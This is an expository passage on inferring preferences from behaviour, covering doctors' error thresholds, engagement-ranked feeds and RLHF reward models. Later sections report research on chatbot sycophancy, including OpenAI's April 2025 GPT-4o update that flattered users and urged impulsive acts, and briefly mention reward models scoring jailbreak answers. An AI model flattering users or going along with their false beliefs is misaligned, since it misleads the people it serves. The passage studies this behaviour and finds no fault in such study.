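We learn about a doctor's error costs from the borderline patients, because the decisions in the first and last rows are consistent with almost any doctor's values. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in the extreme case, where every patient is certainly ill or certainly healthy, no method can recover the costs from any number of decisions. They give the example of quarantine, where an official weighs public health against freedom of movement. Nobody would detain a traveller whose perfectly accurate test is negative, so we can infer how the official weighs the two only from uncertain cases, such as a traveller with some symptoms and no test.

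### How many decisions it takes

Suppose an observer wants to find the threshold to within ε, with at most a probability δ of failing. It is enough to see the doctor treat one patient whose risk is less than ε above the threshold and turn away one whose risk is less than ε below it. Let p_c be the density of cases near the threshold, so that each of these narrow bands contains a share of at least p_c × ε of all patients. The chance that m patients in a row all miss a given band is then at most (1 − p_c × ε)^m. Keeping this below δ/2 for each band takes about

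m = ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions. If patients' risks range evenly from 0 to 100%, p_c is 1, and finding the threshold to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 369 decisions. In an emergency room where most patients are obviously well or obviously ill, the density near the threshold might be a tenth of that, and the observer would need about 3,700. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no other method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

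Asking people about error costs is much quicker than inferring them from observed decisions. In metric elicitation, the researcher chooses each question, so halving the estimation error takes only a few more comparisons. An observer has to wait for patients whose cases are informative, and needs twice as many decisions to halve the error.

Low thresholds need more precision here too. If a threshold near 2% is known only to within one percentage point, the cost ratio could be anywhere between 32 and 99. Narrowing that range to between 45 and 55 means finding the threshold to within 0.2 points, which takes 1,845 decisions if risks are spread evenly. Screening programmes need fewer, because most of the people they see have low risks. If risks near 2% are five times as common as under an even spread, the number falls to 369.

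### Doctors who ignore some of the evidence

Real doctors don't use every piece of information perfectly, but an observer can still infer error costs from some kinds of imperfect decisions. Suppose a hurried doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignores the ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. One group of patients has an average risk of 12% given their blood pressure and heart rate, and the doctor treats all of them. The ECG would show that two thirds of the group have a risk of 3% and the rest 30%. A second group has an average risk of 8%, and the doctor treats none of them, although the ECG would show that a quarter have a risk of 26% and the rest 2%.

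An observer who includes the ECG when calculating risk sees the doctor treat at 3% risk and refuse to treat at 26%, which no cost ratio can explain. If the observer calculates risk from blood pressure and heart rate alone, the decisions fit a ratio between 7 and 11.5, as before. Laidlaw and Russell show that this method works in general when the observer knows which limited set of rules the doctor is choosing from, as long as changing the costs only ever moves patients in one direction, from "treat" to "don't treat" or the reverse. It takes about as many decisions as inferring a perfect doctor's costs.

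If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, the observer has to infer that from the decisions too. This is still sometimes possible, but the number of decisions needed can grow with the square of the precision, so an estimate ten times as precise may need a hundred times as many decisions.

If the observer knows only that a doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, even unlimited data can't determine the costs. Random slips need a different method, because a single careless decision can leave no threshold that fits all the data. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (Li, Wu and Mao, 2025) develops an efficient one for more complicated decisions, such as planning problems. The method allows for measurement errors and for experts who deviate from their best choice, but it assumes that these deviations average out to zero in any given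 situation, which isn't true of a doctor who always errs in the same direction.

### Mistaking a belief for a preference

The assumption most likely to fail is that the observer knows the probabilities as the doctor saw them. Suppose three doctors all consider a miss 9 times as bad as needless treatment, so each treats whenever they think the risk is at least 10%. The first judges risks correctly. The second recently missed a heart attack and now estimates every risk at three times its true value. The third estimates every risk at half its true value. The observer knows every patient's true risk.

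| Doctor | Threshold in the doctor's mind | Threshold the observer sees | Ratio the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges risks correctly | 10% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| Triples them | 10% | 3.3% | 29 to 1 |
| Halves them | 10% | 20% | 4 to 1 |

The observer would conclude that the second doctor is very worried about misses and the third is not very worried about them. More data would make the observer more confident in both conclusions, because the second doctor's decisions match those of a well-informed doctor with a ratio of 29 to 1.

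This matters when a designer builds the inferred ratio into a system. A system with accurate risk estimates and a ratio of 29 to 1 would treat a patient whose risk is 5%. The second doctor would treat that patient too, but only because they think the risk is 15%, and they would not if they knew the true figure. The system would repeat the doctor's mistake because the designer took it for a preference.

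Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that their method requires the true probabilities, and say that statisticians have many ways to estimate them. Those estimates help an observer who lacks data, but when the doctor is wrong about the probabilities, the observer needs the doctor's own estimates. The simplest remedy is to have the doctor record a probability with each decision, at least for a sample of patients. Another is to tell the doctor how often such patients turn out to be ill and see whether the threshold changes.

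The same confusion affects testing for discrimination, one of the more attractive uses of the method. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating separate thresholds for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance. If a doctor treats insured patients when their risk reaches 10% and uninsured patients when it reaches 20%, the inferred ratios are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. The doctor may care less about missing a heart attack in someone without insurance, or may underestimate how often uninsured people have them. Uninsured patients with risks between 10% and 20% go untreated either way, but better information would fix this only if the cause is the underestimate.

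Like the standard gamble, the method gives the wrong ratio for people who overweight small probabilities. The inferred ratio also reflects the decision-maker's own error costs. A doctor who orders treatment for fear of a lawsuit reveals how bad a miss would be for the doctor, which may be quite different from how bad it would be for the patient.

### When people do things they don't want to do

An observer can check whether a patient had a heart attack without asking the doctor, but only the user of a video feed knows whether they wanted to see a video. Platforms therefore tend to infer this from engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. If people engage with things they would rather not have seen, this training objective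 counts those false positives as successes.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

In their mathematical model, each user has an impulsive side, which they call system 1, and a considered side, system 2. The considered side decides whether to open the app. It wants 1 / (1 − q) items on average, each worth v, while the time spent on an item could have been worth W elsewhere. After that it has had enough. But each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive side, and then the user moves straight on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. The extra items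 bring the considered side nothing and still cost W each, so on average

benefit of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

items consumed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user always wants five items on average, and only moreishness varies:

| Moreishness (p) | Items consumed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
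| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would give the user a benefit of −1.5, so the user stays away. A platform that saw only the middle column would count each change as an improvement until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

The platform can't detect the problem from session length, because better content lengthens sessions too. A user who consumes nine items and wants all of them gets a benefit of 18, compared with 6 for the user in the third row.

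More moreish content can be better for the user if it is also more valuable. If the value of each item rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1, the user's benefit increases until p is about 0.55, then falls, reaching zero at about 0.94. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's benefit only while p is below about 0.55. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide in general when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Otherwise, choosing content by engagement can favour content that hooks people or takes longer to give them what they came for, such as a series of instructional videos where one short video would do.

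The model assumes that the user's considered side is always right about what is good for them. That is debatable, since someone may plan to watch documentaries but be happier with comedies. The model also assumes that the platform wants to help its users. This makes the result more worrying, because a platform that earns money from viewing time has less reason to look for the problem.

### Audits of Twitter and X

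In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 responses. A browser extension hid and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

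| | Latest tweets | Chosen by the algorithm | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted, all tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wanted, political tweets | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The algorithm barely improved on showing the latest tweets, and for political tweets it did worse. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm. The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

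The gap in what people wanted is real but small. For political tweets, it is equivalent to about 3 tweets in 100 changing from "yes" to "no". The gap may be small partly because the two lists shared, on average, more than two of their ten tweets. Even the algorithm's political tweets got more "yes" than "no" answers, so engagement was a flawed but not useless guide to what people wanted.

Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's tweets by the answers and kept the top ten. The new lists were less angry, partisan and hostile. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Giving users what they ask for may therefore still harm third parties. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced it without showing people more from their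 own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so the exercise can't show what a whole platform ranked this way would look like. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the kind of engagement matters. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024 and compared the values these users said they held, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts people followed correlated with their own at 0.30 on average. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated with users' own at −0.15.

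Likes and reposts also matched people's values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, presumably because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues note that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An angry reply to an unwanted post may therefore count heavily in the post's favor and lead to more posts like it. They have not tested this effect directly. The figures for replies also probably rest on only a few dozen posts, since the study had 961 usable interactions and only 6.8% of interactions were replies.

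### Why companies still use behaviour

The main argument for using behavioural data is that it is plentiful. Meta says that likes and other interactions give it "billions of examples". At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, a satisfaction question appears on about 0.5% of video views, and people respond less than 2% of the time, which leaves fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. Volunteers for the research news service POPROX rarely fill in its weekly surveys, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025). A platform that trained only on survey answers would have very little information about most of its users, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

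What people say can also mislead, as the surveys on cancer screening showed, and their behaviour does contain information about satisfaction. Kuaishou's users engage more than usual with videos they call satisfying and less with those they don't.

As a compromise, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out where engagement can be trusted. If the changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction, the platform can keep using its behavioural data. If satisfaction falls, it should rely on that data less. The platform can also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare that with how much they actually spend. In the third row of the table above, users want five items and consume nine, so this comparison would reveal the problem.

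### Training on satisfaction

Companies have recently gone further and trained their ranking systems on survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model that predicts how people would answer the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It takes the main system's engagement predictions as inputs, so a few answers can help interpret a lot of behaviour. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

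Kuaishou's changes were much smaller. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) gave the survey answers their own set of parameters so that the far larger volume of behavioural data would not overwhelm them. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about 0.5% in both.

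In both tests satisfaction and engagement rose together, so at least some of the improvements that users want don't reduce viewing time. The results are weaker evidence that people are better off, because ratings would be expected to rise if they come from the same question that the model learned to predict. A more demanding test would train the model on one question and measure answers to another, such as whether people regretted the time they spent. Neither test shows what a company would do if satisfaction rose and watch time fell.

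In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked Meta's users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The answers predicted next-day return better than engagement did, and better than asking whether a video matched users' interests or was worth their time. Ranking with a model that predicted these answers increased both engagement and retention in a 14-day experiment.

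In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, returning to an app is a better signal of value than staying on it, because users decide deliberately whether to open it. But the signal is coarse, since a user who consumes 14 items for a benefit of 1 still returns, just like a user who consumes 5 for a benefit of 10. If people also open the app on impulse, returning may reflect habit as well as value.

A platform's own actions affect the behaviour it learns from, whatever signal it uses. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%, and overall use by 2.18%. Luo's explanation is that the campaign exposed users to content the recommender would not normally have tried on them, users wanted a lot of it, and the recommender learned to show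 more. The effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended, so an evaluation that ignored what the recommender was learning from the campaign would have missed much of its impact.

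## Learning preferences from comparisons of outputs

For chatbots, a reward model takes the place of the cost matrix. Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one, and the developer fits the reward model to many such choices. Training a language model to score highly on the reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Error costs affect the finished system only to the extent that raters' choices reflect them and the fitting formula preserves them.

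### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the formula gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers the output with the higher reward depends only on the gap between the two rewards. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the gap is 1, and 95% when the gap is 3. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change these probabilities.

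Developers fit the rewards by minimising log loss on the raters' choices. If raters choose output A over output B in a share p of many comparisons, the loss is lowest when A's reward minus B's is ln(p / (1 − p)).

Training on these rewards ideally multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward / λ), as in Gans's analysis, where λ is the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ = 1, a reward gap of 3 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 20. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and applies the same formula to the language model's own probabilities.

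### Equal rejection rates, unequal harm

Suppose a chatbot has a good answer to a question about a painkiller, and two flawed versions of it. One misspells the drug's name and the other gives ten times the safe dose. Raters prefer the good answer to each flawed version 95% of the time. Both flawed answers then have a reward ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.9, below the good one, so correcting the overdose raises the reward no more than correcting the misspelling. With λ = 1, training makes each flawed answer 19 times rarer relative to the good answer.

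When two outputs differ only slightly in quality, raters waver, and they reject the worse one more consistently as the difference grows. The gap therefore reflects the size of small differences, but not of large ones. For the overdose to have ten times the misspelling's gap, raters would have to choose it only about once in 19¹⁰ comparisons, or one in six trillion, and real raters click the wrong button far more often than that. The overdose may also be harder to spot. If raters reject it only 80% of the time, its gap is ln 4, or 1.4, less than half the misspelling's.

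The same problem affects the choice between whole models. If one training run fixes misspellings in three answers and another fixes an overdose in one, raters who compare each new model with the old one will record three improvements for the first run and one for the second. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that binary choices are the wrong kind of data for finding the best model, because that requires knowing how much better each answer is.

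### Asking how much better

Many raters say whether one answer is slightly better or much better than the other. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers most often keep only the choice. Two simple changes to the loss use the strength rating, m, as well. The margin loss, which Meta proposed for its Llama 2 model, subtracts m from the reward gap before applying the formula, so a stronger preference needs a bigger gap. The scaled loss, which *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) analyses, multiplies the ordinary loss by m.

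To calculate the effect of these losses in the painkiller example, suppose raters call the good answer "slightly better" than the misspelled one (m = 1) and "much better" than the overdose (m = 3). The 5% who choose a flawed answer give the same strength ratings as everyone else.

| Loss | Ideal gap, misspelling | Ideal gap, overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Margin | 3.9 | 5.9 |
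| Scaled | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The scaled loss does not change the ideal gaps. The scaling matters when the reward model cannot fit every comparison, much as class weights matter when a classifier is too simple. If the reward model scores the overdose 3 points above the good answer, the scaled loss is 9.1, compared with 3.0 for the ordinary loss. The ideal gap does grow, however, to ln 57, or 4.0, if the raters who choose the overdose by mistake call it only slightly better.

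The scaled loss seems to work better in practice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses it because earlier experiments found that it beat both alternatives, and Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. But neither method determines which numbers to assign to the verbal ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scale of 1, 3 and 10 for slightly better, better and much better. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses equal steps by default. On either scale, an answer could be rated "much better" because it explains something more clearly or because it avoids a lethal mistake.

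*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses strength ratings more thoroughly, with a loss designed for ordered categories. On a standard test, the new reward model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for an ordinary one. When it was wrong, it preferred the worse answer by 0.5 points on average, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary model. Some of that drop could be because the new model's scores cover a narrower range. The paper uses "severity" to mean the size of the scoring mistake, not the harm that a bad answer does to a user.

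Raters can express in money how strongly they prefer an answer, which gives a scale with no upper limit. Whitfill and Slocum collected 25,000 judgements of what people would pay for better answers, and found that models trained with this information did better on benchmarks than models trained on choices alone. But willingness to pay depends on how rich the rater is, and a rater may not know what a correct dose, for example, is worth to the person who asked.

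### Separate rewards for separate aims

Another remedy is to stop asking raters which answer is better overall. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* what can go wrong when one reward covers two aims. They trained reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

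| Comparisons used | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model had no way to distinguish which aim each comparison was based on, so a harmful answer could still score well if it was very helpful. For the last row, the researchers trained a model to output a range of possible scores for each answer, then used a score from the very bottom of that range. An answer that does well on one aim and badly on the other has a wide range, so this method lowers its score.

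Keeping the aims apart is simpler if the developer knows which aim each comparison belongs to. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave one language model several output layers and trained each on comparisons for a single aim, such as honesty or harmlessness. The model chooses each word by combining the layers' outputs, using weights that anyone can change without retraining. In their experiments, changing the weights moved the model's behaviour smoothly towards the chosen aim and had little effect on the others.

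Giving dangerous errors a separate reward partly solves the problem of severity. The developer can give that reward ten times the weight, which produces a gap of 29 for the overdose without anyone collecting six trillion comparisons. But the developer has to choose that weight, which amounts to choosing a cost ratio. Each separate reward is also still learned from comparisons, so it can't distinguish a dangerous dose from a fatal one if raters reject both equally often.

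Separate aims also need more labels, because raters have to judge each pair once for every aim. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, try to reduce this labeling by requesting only the labels that should change the model most. With two aims and 1,800 labels, one model earned an average reward of 10.7 with their method and 9.4 with labels chosen at random. With four or five aims, the advantage nearly disappeared (80.0 against 79.7, and 69.6 against 69.5). They also found that leaving out pairs on which the aims conflict, as some developers do, can make the trained model worse.

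### When raters prefer agreement

Learning from comparisons assumes that raters choose the output that is best for users. A rater comparing answers about a painkiller's dose won't take the drug, so a wrong answer won't harm them, and a rater who doesn't know the right dose may prefer the more confident answer. Raters may also prefer answers that agree with the person asking, which can train the system to flatter users and go along with their mistakes. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

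Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe how training amplifies a slight preference for agreement. Suppose a user's question contains a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time. Raters prefer answers that agree over answers that correct the user 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. With λ = 0.25, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5 / 0.25), or 7.4, so the trained model agrees 76% of the time. If the original model had almost always corrected the user, the same gap would have raised the agreement rate by far fewer percentage points.

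The average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one, taken over all such pairs, determines which kind of answer has the higher average reward, so a few lopsided pairs can outweigh many close ones. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the correcting answers have a slightly higher average reward.

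Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The answers that went along with the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made the final answer more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the rest.

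Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common (0.5 in the example above). Such agreement is hard to detect because it can be as subtle as leaving out an inconvenient fact. A language model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

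They also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person is the most likely to share the mistake. If they are right, chatbot users are in one respect worse judges than hired raters, even though it is the users who suffer the consequences of an error.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which users' ratings seem to have helped make a chatbot sycophantic. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

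The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose, for example, that the main reward favours a frank answer by 1 point and the thumbs reward favours a flattering one by 2. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

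The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small share of users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was poorly suited to detecting a fault that came from training on users' approval.

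By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over such problems even when user trials look good.

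This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the rewards or the results of training without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so outsiders cannot tell how much that data contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

### Experiments on flattering answers

Controlled experiments suggest that people can give high ratings to answers that serve them badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got endorsement felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to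 apologise or make amends. Yet across the three experiments, people rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats they were more willing to use the endorsing chatbot again.

Some of the 800 may have been in the right, and for them apologising less was not a mistake. The other two experiments avoid this problem by using disputes in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects there were larger. None of the three had a neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. The experiments therefore compare endorsement with disapproval, and can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot is worse than no chatbot.

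People may knowingly choose a chatbot for reasons other than the usefulness of its advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. If users can only rate whether an answer was good, their ratings don't distinguish between these reasons.

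In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions. They first tested how well each version stuck to the truth when a simulated user kept objecting. About 400 people then used the four versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
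| Told to agree as much as possible | 8.7% |

People found the accurate version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the sycophantic version, the mildly sycophantic version, and the model without special instructions. But they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the model without special instructions. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly, although with about 50 people per version the study could have missed a modest difference.

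The main evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), in which 1,500 people faced 30 kinds of decision, from investing to sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people apart. When the decisions had a correct answer, the chatbot also made people slightly more accurate.

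These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Slanted advice can be worse than frank advice but better than none, especially about an investment, where even a flattering chatbot mentions some useful facts. In a quarrel, the most important fact is often the other person's point of view, which the sycophantic answers in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were less likely to include.

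Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to be even more sycophantic, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. Together with Naveed and Fain's results, this suggests that approval peaks near chatbots' current level of agreeableness. Training on users' ratings would then move a frank model back towards that level, but would not necessarily make models ever more flattering.

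### Users with conflicting costs

Even perfectly informed raters who cared only about users would face another problem, because wrong answers harm some users more than others. Suppose a chatbot is 70% sure of an answer. A right answer is worth +1 to every user, and not answering is worth 0. A wrong answer is worth −1 to 80% of users and −9 to the other 20%, who might be checking a drug dose. Answering is then worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 to the first group and 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 to the second.

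| Policy | Relaxed users (80%) | Cautious users (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0.4 | −2.0 | −0.08 |
| Answer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the relaxed users | 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 |

If users vote on whether the chatbot should answer, 80% vote for answering and 20% vote against. A reward model fitted to those votes gives answering a reward ln 4 (about 1.4) higher than silence, even though answering everyone is worse on average than answering nobody.

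More votes would not help. If the cautious users' penalty for a wrong answer were 3 instead of 9, they would still vote against answering, because 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. The votes would be the same, but answering everyone would now be worth 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28 on average, so the best policy would change from not answering to answering.

Comparisons of finished answers can contain even less information. If raters can see whether an answer is right, both groups prefer a right answer to no answer, and no answer to a wrong one. Over many questions like this one, 70% of comparisons favour answering, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 1,000.

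### Hidden context and distortion

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Here the hidden context is the group each user belongs to, and in the jailbreak experiment it was the aim by which raters judged each pair. They prove that with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. They also prove that no method relying on such comparisons alone can always rank answers by average utility.

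Their example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The reward model learns that such information is unpopular, so the chatbot stops showing it even to the poorer students who need it.

Even when people disagree, a ranking learned from their comparisons matches the ranking by average utility if their tastes vary around each answer's average in the same random way for every answer. The two rankings differ when a minority has much more at stake than everyone else on particular questions, such as those about drug doses and grants.

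This theory assumes that people always choose what they prefer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead assumes that each user's choices are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that user's own utilities. Noise helps because people choose less consistently when less is at stake. In the 70% example, relaxed users would choose answering 60% of the time and cautious users 12% of the time, giving the worse policy a narrow majority of 50.3% overall. If everyone's choices were noisier, so that a difference in utility counted for half as much, the figure would be 49.4% and the better policy would win.

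Gölz and colleagues measure the remaining loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average utility a model could achieve to the average it does achieve. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and β measures how consistently people choose. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If a fifth of users value answer A at 1 and B at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and B at 0.1, each answer wins almost exactly half of the comparisons, although A is worth 0.20 on average and B only 0.08. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can tell which answer is better, so a distortion of about 2.5, or β / 2, is unavoidable.

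RLHF can do much worse, because its distortion can grow exponentially with β when the language model has to stay close to the original. In the example that proves this, most comparisons involve an answer C that the original model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the rare ones between A and B, and ranks A and B in the wrong order. Training cannot make C common without moving the language model too far from the original, so it shifts probability from the better of A and B to the worse.

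An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does not use a reward. It looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mix within the permitted distance from the original model. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum. That is an advantage, but it would not help the cautious users if everyone voted consistently, because answering would still win 80% of the time.

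These figures are all worst cases, and ordinary training may do far better. The exponential result also holds only when the compared answers differ greatly from those the original model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF performs under the same limit when developers compare the original model's own outputs.

### Averages, personal models and settings

A developer who knew everyone's costs could average them. A wrong answer costs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6 on average, so the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 2.6 / 3.6 = 72% sure. If it is 70% sure, it should stay silent, which is the better of the two uniform policies. But averaging requires a common scale for different people's costs, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the cautious users claimed that a wrong answer cost them 90, the threshold would rise to 95%, higher than the 90% that suits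 even them. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count, the voting rule in their result, can also reward misreporting.

Averaging also loses the 0.32 that comes from treating the two groups differently. A personal reward model is meant to capture that gain by learning each user's preferences from that user's choices. Even if it puts only 90% of each group in the right category, the average is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.25. It does better than silence if it categorizes more than 56% of each group correctly.

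A personal reward model needs several choices from each identifiable user. Gölz and colleagues point out that developers cannot sort anonymous raters into groups when each may have made only one comparison. Learning a few weights per person, on top of shared rewards for separate aims, would take less data than learning a whole reward model. The more serious objection is that a personal model learns from the feedback of the person who wrote the prompt, which is the feedback Shapira and colleagues suspect most. It could learn that one user is cautious about doses and that another likes his business plan to be praised, and act on both.

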